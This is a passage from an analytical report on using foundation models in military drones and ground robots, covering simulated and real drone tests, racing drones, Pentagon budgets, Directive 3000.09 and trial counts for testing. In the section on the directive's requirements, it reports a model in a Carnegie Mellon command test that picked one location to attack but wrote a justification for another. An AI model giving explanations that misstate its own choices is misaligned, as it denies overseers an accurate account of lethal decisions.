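Large models lost moving targets largely because they answered slowly. Outdoors, the targets moved at only 0.3 metres a second, about a fifth of walking pace. But each step carried the drone at most 3 metres and took up to 2.5 seconds, and the drone then had to wait for the model's next answer. If it hovers during the wait, it averages 0.77 metres a second with GPT-5 and 0.5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Against a target moving away at 0.3 metres a second, GPT-5 therefore closes the gap more than twice as fast as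 Gemini.

Thinking longer lowered success with moving targets. When Park and colleagues removed the option to pause and think, average success rose from 29 to 38 per cent, though they had also changed the prompt slightly. In a second simulator, only about 0.4 seconds of simulated time passed while the model spent four seconds answering, and Claude Opus 5's average success with moving targets rose to 71 per cent. Its score for still targets also rose, so the different scenes must explain part of the improvement.

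Small models also often failed to stop. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough in 63 per cent of its flights but succeeded in only 21 per cent, usually because it never declared arrival. Park and colleagues trained Cosmos3-Edge-2B further on examples made from public pictures with known distances. Its success rate rose from 0 to 31 per cent, but the share of flights in which it came close enough rose only from 26 to 32 per cent, so the training mainly taught the model to recognise that it had arrived.

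On a real drone, the DJI Tello, the small retrained model succeeded in 11 of 20 flights, Gemini 3.7 Flash in nine and Claude Opus 5 in six. A lead of two flights is weak evidence by itself, but the pattern fits the simulation results. Gemini succeeded in nine of ten flights with still targets, against six for the retrained model, but failed all ten with moving targets, where the retrained model succeeded in five. The models ran on other computers and sent their instructions to the drone by radio, so these flights don't test on-board computing.

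In the *commanding* test, a model either flew four drones itself or gave written orders to four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each flying one drone. All nine models that had no further training scored higher as commanders. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 50 to 93 per cent and the original Cosmos model from 0 to 33. Most models also got a better pilot when they commanded, so their gains don't isolate the effect of commanding. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 offers the fairest comparison because it was both commander and pilot, and it improved from 53 to 77 per cent.

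The hardest commanding task was to read three numbered signs, add the numbers and send a drone down the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten simulated runs, and no other commander succeeded in more than four. In real flights with two drones, Gemini succeeded in five of six attempts and Claude in three of six. General intelligence helped most with planning, which meant dividing the search and combining the results, and least with keeping up with a moving object.

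### Drone racing without a language model

Racing drones fly much faster than any of these, using networks that can't follow instructions. In June 2022, three champion pilots raced software from the University of Zurich after a week's practice on the track. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that a policy trained by trial and error beat all three in time trials, but a motion-capture system gave it nearly perfect information about its position. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) describes another Zurich system, Swift, which won races in 2022 using only the drone's own sensors and computer. Swift combined a network that detects the gates with motion sensing and a learned flight policy.

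A contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 gave drones less outside help. The rules allowed one forward-facing camera, required all perception to run on board and banned external aids, according to *MonoRace* (2026), which describes the winning drone. It also beat champion human pilots. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that another team on the podium reached 43 km/h in the main time trial and over 59 km/h in a drag race. The time-trial speed is 12 metres a second, some 34 times the speed of the *VLM-MPPI* flights. However, in a test described in *On Your Own* (2025), the human pilot appears to have been faster than the autonomous drone, at 5.04 seconds against 5.60.

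A racing network flies a marked course with gates it has learned to detect, and it couldn't search for a lorry with a blue cover. Racing results are therefore strong evidence about actuation but provide little evidence about choosing where to go. For a fast drone, they suggest using a general model to pick the goal and a small trained network to fly there.

### Is off-road driving different?

A ground vehicle is easier to keep stable than a quadrotor, and it can stop while a model computes its next action. Conventional software can hold a steering angle or a speed. Off-road, it is harder to judge which ground will carry the vehicle. A laser scanner may show grass and a rock at the same height, but a robot can drive through only the grass. Maps rarely show mud, fallen branches or recent shell holes.

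Broad visual knowledge could help here, because a general-purpose model has been trained on many photographs of grass, rocks, ruts and standing water, mostly taken from near the ground. The model could raise the penalty for map squares that look like deep mud, and an ordinary route search could then find a way around them. The image still won't show how deep a puddle is or whether someone has buried a mine.

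How quickly the model must answer depends on speed. A vehicle moving at speed *v* that needs *t* seconds to recognise an obstacle and then brakes at a rate *a* travels

*d* = *v* *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

before it stops. At 30 km/h, with braking of 4 metres per second squared on loose ground, a detector that takes 0.1 seconds needs a clear view of 9.5 metres. A VLM that takes 1 second needs 17 metres, and one that takes 5.7 seconds needs 56. At 5 km/h, even the slowest needs only about 8 metres. A supply robot could therefore use a model that would be useless on a fast vehicle.

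Methods that predate foundation models set a high baseline for driving along a known route. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's Grand Challenge, a 132-mile desert course, and the fastest took just under seven hours. The organisers supplied the route as a list of coordinates, so the vehicles had to stay on a passable track and avoid obstacles, but did not have to decide where to go.

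Recent military evidence is weaker. Nobody has published a comparison of a foundation model and a conventional system driving over the same ground, so neither Tencore's run of nearly 20 km in Ukraine nor Scout AI's drive in California shows that a foundation model drives better.

Such a comparison should report distance, speed and the number of times a person had to take over, since a developer can reduce takeovers by driving more slowly. It also needs long distances. If takeovers happen at random at a rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of none in *D* kilometres is e^(−*rD*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*D*. A 20 km run without a takeover would therefore be compatible with one every 7 km or so. A developer who wants to show fewer than one per 100 km needs about 300 km without a takeover, on ground the system hasn't seen before.

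## What are armed forces buying, and what do their rules let them field?

American budget documents show large sums for drones but give almost no detail on how much would go to foundation models. The Pentagon's rules don't forbid a weapon that runs on a foundation model, but they require convincing tests, which would be hard to run on a general-purpose model. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that select their own targets.

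### A $54.6 billion request

The largest sum is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that develops and tests drones and the software to coordinate them. It took over from Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The Pentagon asked Congress to give DAWG $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

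Most of that money may never arrive, because only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget laws by a simple majority. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2026) puts all the defence money requested this way at $350 billion, about 15 per cent of which is for DAWG. Breaking Defense wrote in April that further reconciliation bills were unlikely in later years and that the increase could be a one-year surge. By 3 September, Congress had passed neither of the two annual defence acts for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

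The whole request is for research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented it with Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said this money can buy equipment, though typically not a large quantity of any one item. Hurst said DAWG was already testing companies' drones and "orchestration tools for autonomy" and giving the companies live feedback. The request is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon expects autonomy to be useful, but it doesn't show which kind works.

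The officials described the money in broad terms, without dividing it among aircraft, guidance, command software and AI models. The split could remain unclear even after a reconciliation law passes. The Congressional Research Service says the 2025 reconciliation law lacked the usual explanatory statement tying each provision to a budget line. The service's own figures also exclude classified spending.

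### Which functions does the money visibly buy?

The other American programmes reveal a little more about what each one pays for.

| Programme | Sum or status | What it visibly pays for | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | $54.6 billion requested | Development of drones and coordination software | Not broken down |
| Drone Dominance, first round | About $150 million planned | 30,000 one-way attack drones | Actuation, plus whatever guidance each maker includes |
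| Orchestrator Prize | Up to $100 million | Software that turns orders into tasks | Command interface and some planning |
| Maven Smart System | Programme of record since March 2026 | Targeting software for headquarters | Target identification and planning |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for October 2027 | Staff, training and buying power | None directly |

Drone Dominance is a series of contests in which soldiers try out drones and the Pentagon orders the best. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* reports that 11 of more than two dozen makers won orders in the first round, held at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026. The scores covered long-distance and urban strikes, ease of use and production capacity. None of these measures autonomy directly, though good guidance software could raise a drone's score by making it easier to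 fly.

The planned orders average $5,000 per drone, ten times the price of the FPV drone in the earlier examples. If a $5,000 drone succeeded three times in four, each success would cost about $6,700. A drone that always succeeded could therefore carry about $1,700 of extra computing for the same cost per success, compared with $300 for the FPV drone. The American programme leaves much more room in the budget for an on-board vision-language model (VLM), but the published results don't show whether any of the 11 makers used one.

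Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it its own place in long-term budgets and makes it harder to cancel than an experiment. CSIS describes Maven as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons. But Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and it doesn't yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones. The Navy, Air Force and Army are each building their own connecting software, and drone makers supply more, so spending on command software is spread across many contracts.

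The Orchestrator Prize is the clearest example of funding for a function that language models could perform, and it equals less than 0.2 per cent of the DAWG request. Language models could still be important to the Pentagon, because a model costs little compared with an aircraft, and its cost may be included in a larger software contract, as Claude's was in Palantir's work on Maven. If a drone maker downloads a free model such as Qwen or Gemma, the model won't appear in any budget.

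Foreign spending is also hard to divide by function. Ukraine's reported drone budget for 2026 has no breakdown by type of guidance. Russia is building Svod, a counterpart to Ukraine's Delta, while its drone units already use civilian-made software called Glaz/Groza. According to CSIS, Russia has in effect shelved a 20-year-old plan for a grand military network in favour of these simpler tools. Both countries started with software that front-line units had asked for, which may be a better sign of usefulness than budget size.

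### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the armed forces' adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do things normally left to the Army, Navy and other services. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", so that front-line units and engineers can change equipment together without waiting for the Pentagon.

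The command is still only a plan. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, and each service will set up a matching command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November gave the team until the end of December to confer with Congress about the new powers and until 7 January to nominate a commander. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

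Critics expect weak oversight. Turse (2026) reports in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command was meant to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. Hegseth also set up Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, with Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey among its directors. Musk's companies and Luckey's Anduril compete for the kind of contracts the study could recommend.

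Combat tests a weapon against an enemy who jams, hides and adapts in ways that no test range can fully copy. Ukraine has improved its drones this way. But combat is a poor place to measure how often a weapon selects the wrong target. Nobody controls the conditions, investigators may never reach the wreckage, and the people harmed by a failure haven't agreed to a test. Battlefield trials could show whether a drone copes with jamming, once other tests have established that it recognises its targets.

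### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has a directive that sets conditions on autonomy in weapons. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters when the current version came out (Breaking Defense (2023)).

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An officer who knows how a drone behaves might satisfy it when sending the drone into a small area known to contain only enemy tanks, but might not when sending it into a town.

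Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests showing, among other things, that they complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get input from an operator, and a drone that has lost its link can only stop. The Department of Defense also wants technology that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. A VLM can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. In the Carnegie Mellon command test, one model chose a location to attack but wrote a justification for attacking a different one.

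The third condition is that three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A slightly different group of three must approve it before it is fielded. The main exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, as the Phalanx gun does.

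Whether a weapon needs this review does not depend on the type of AI it uses. Suppose a laboratory puts a VLM on a loitering munition. If an operator selects each target and the VLM can only call off the attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, but it still needs testing. If the VLM may choose any working tank in a valley, the weapon needs both approvals. A weapon that can be switched into this second mode also needs review, even if its users intend to leave the mode off most of the time.

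Approval covers a particular version of a weapon. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Replacing one language model with another would plausibly count as a substantial change of algorithm, but the directive leaves "substantially" to judgement.

Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

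### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. By early December there was no public sign of the update, though the department could have completed it without publishing it.

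The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Horowitz is less worried. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues wrote the present version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

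The memorandum could support either expectation. It calls for rapid adoption of the most advanced models and criticises "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, possibly in classified form. Those methods may affect which systems the military fields more than the memorandum's wording does.

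Congress may write its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence act would turn the review process into law. People would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses. NOTUS objects that the draft doesn't specify what human judgement should look like. The objection is fair, because the draft lists features that make judgement possible but doesn't set how much judgement an attack requires. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

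Enforcing the rules also takes people. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive defines and allows weapons that select targets without an operator. It is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop. Because the two meanings allow very different weapons, the updated text will be more informative than official assurances about it.

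### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test

Horowitz told Schneider that it is hard even to work out how the military should test large language models for safety-critical uses.

*A vision-language model's inputs are open-ended.* A Phalanx gun's radar measures a few quantities, such as an object's speed and distance, so engineers can test the gun across the whole range of each. A trained detector receives a huge variety of pictures but can give only a fixed set of answers. A vision-language model accepts almost any picture and text and can answer with almost any sentence. Engineers can narrow this by allowing only a few questions and accepting only "yes", "no" or "unsure". That makes the model easier to test but gives up some of the breadth that justified using it.

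*The wording of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy.* In the tests on photographs of military vehicles described earlier, telling the model to list a vehicle's features before naming it helped GPT-4o but made a small model less accurate. Testing a model with one wording therefore doesn't show how well it works with another. Developers can avoid this problem in a drone that checks its target by fixing the question in advance, but not in a command interface, which is meant to let people speak in their own words.

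*The model changes.* Suppliers replace their models several times a year, and a new version can be better on average but worse at one task. A drone can carry a frozen copy of a downloaded model, but a model in a supplier's data centre could change without the user noticing. To prevent this, Trump's memorandum requires that no company be able to materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. But it also calls for the newest models "without delay". Each new version needs fresh tests, so a military that wants to adopt new models without delay will have to test them very quickly or accept weaker evidence.

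### How many trials would be enough?

By the formula used for the Carnegie Mellon tests, the Pentagon would need 299 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model recognises valid targets correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. If one trial failed, it would need 473 in total. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, so the number of trials grows with every condition that could affect the model's answers.

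| What the tests cover | Conditions | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 1 | 299 |
| Day and night | 2 | 598 |
| Each in clear weather, rain and snow | 6 | 1,794 |
| Each in open country, woodland and towns | 18 | 5,382 |
| Each with four kinds of target | 72 | 21,528 |
| Each with five wordings of the order | 360 | 107,640 |

Testers could save effort by spreading 299 trials over all the conditions, but a serious weakness might then not show in the average. Suppose a model is perfect in 71 of the 72 conditions and wrong half the time in the other, perhaps at night in snow near a town. If every condition is equally common, the model is still right 99.3 per cent of the time. An army that fights through the winter would get much worse results than that average.

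Requiring a perfect record across so many trials is also unrealistic. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, with a tenth of the failure rate the target allows, would still fail about 22 of the 21,528 trials. A sensible test plan would therefore allow a few failures in each condition and run more trials per condition, which raises the total again.

Running this many trials is practical with recorded pictures. The VLM that Barkley and colleagues ran on a laptop took 5.7 seconds per picture. At that speed, one computer could complete 21,528 trials in about 34 hours and repeat them for each new version of the model. Collecting enough different pictures with known answers is harder, because 299 neighbouring frames of one tank don't count as 299 independent trials.

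The same number of live flights would take 150 days of flying around the clock if each lasted ten minutes. If each flight destroyed a $5,000 drone, testing one version of the model would cost about $108 million. The practical solution is to test recognition mostly on recordings and use fewer flights to check that the recordings resemble what the drone actually sees. Neither kind of test covers disguises the enemy hasn't invented yet.

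A small closed-set detector needs many of the same trials, since it also has to work at night and in snow. But it takes no text prompt, so its results can't vary with the wording, and its makers change it only when they choose to retrain it. It also has a narrower job than a vision-language model that judges whether a vehicle is a wreck, whether its crew has surrendered and whether a sign reads "ambulance", which needs separate trials for each judgement.

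The 99 per cent target is only an example. Horowitz regards an autonomous weapon as ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. By that standard, testers should give the model and trained soldiers the same cases, and a model that errs 5 per cent of the time could pass if the soldiers err more often. Testers would still need many trials if the error rates are close, and they would have to count wrongly attacked civilians separately from missed tanks.

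### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented against a prominent American technology company.

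Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle and even said they made sense, but thought language models weren't ready to power them. Horowitz thinks Anthropic was probably right about the models' limits. He doubts that a weapon using such a model would pass the Pentagon's review, even if the model could run on board. As he understood it, the Pentagon wasn't asking for such a weapon, so the dispute was partly about a request that might come later.

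The Pentagon's answer is implicit in Hegseth's order, which lets the law, but not the supplier, limit how a model is used. A defence official made a similar argument to NOTUS in June, speaking about the directive rather than Anthropic, and said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Trump's memorandum made the principle general policy. It forbids arrangements that let a company block or disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, and it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though it allows temporary exceptions.

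If Horowitz is right, the two sides disagreed more over who should be able to veto Claude's use in a weapon than over what it could safely do there. The Pentagon has a practical reason to oppose an outside veto. A commander can't base plans on a targeting model that its supplier might restrict during a war, as SpaceX restricted the satellite service that Ukrainian interceptor crews relied on.

The argument for letting suppliers set their own limits is that the Pentagon's safeguards are mostly its own policy. "Any lawful use" is broader than "any use that passed review", and the officials who want a weapon can also rewrite the directive. Horowitz answers that commanders want reliable weapons more than anybody, since their lives depend on them. But that incentive is weaker for a weapon that works well and sometimes kills civilians than for one that might miss the enemy or hit its own side.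 Schneider asked what the safeguards are worth if leaders ignore the law. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to work with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

Anthropic can withhold Claude, but it can't stop a drone maker from using a downloaded model. Tests and review apply whichever model a weapon uses, so the Senate's proposal to put them into law could matter more than any one company's contract.

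### Is targeting software a weapon?

The directive applies only to weapons, and officials still tend to think of the drone or missile as the weapon. CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or is the software that commands one. Without this definition, CSIS argues, the directive's tests and reviews would miss the agent that makes the lethal decision.

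CSIS then claims that this would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its proposed definition. A program that translates intercepted messages can contribute to a death, but it doesn't select or engage targets. If senior officials had to review every such program, they would have little time for the dangerous ones.

Under the narrower definition, Maven wouldn't count as autonomous, because a commander approves each strike. The Pentagon could treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which would exempt it from senior review but not from the directive's requirements for realistic testing, a clear interface and records that staff can audit. Testers might use a database that lists a school as a base, to see whether anyone using the system notices. If the software were later allowed to send drones against targets by itself, it would need both senior approvals.

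Just Security argues for a smaller update to the Pentagon's directive. The Pentagon would specify how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, so that a swarm's operators know whether it may chase tanks that have scattered. It would also state where "agentic" software, which plans and carries out a series of steps, belongs in the directive. The existing categories would stay, which would help other governments and companies that already use them.

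Both proposals would have the directive address software. Just Security's version is easier to adopt and would settle cases that soldiers may face soon. CSIS's definition is better at preventing a loophole in which the drone only carries out commands and the software issuing them is not treated as part of the weapon. The Pentagon could close that loophole without a new definition by stating that "select and engage" applies to the whole chain of machines that carries out an attack.

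Horowitz worries most about automation bias among senior leaders. Neither change would address it, because software that only advises still leaves the decision to a person.
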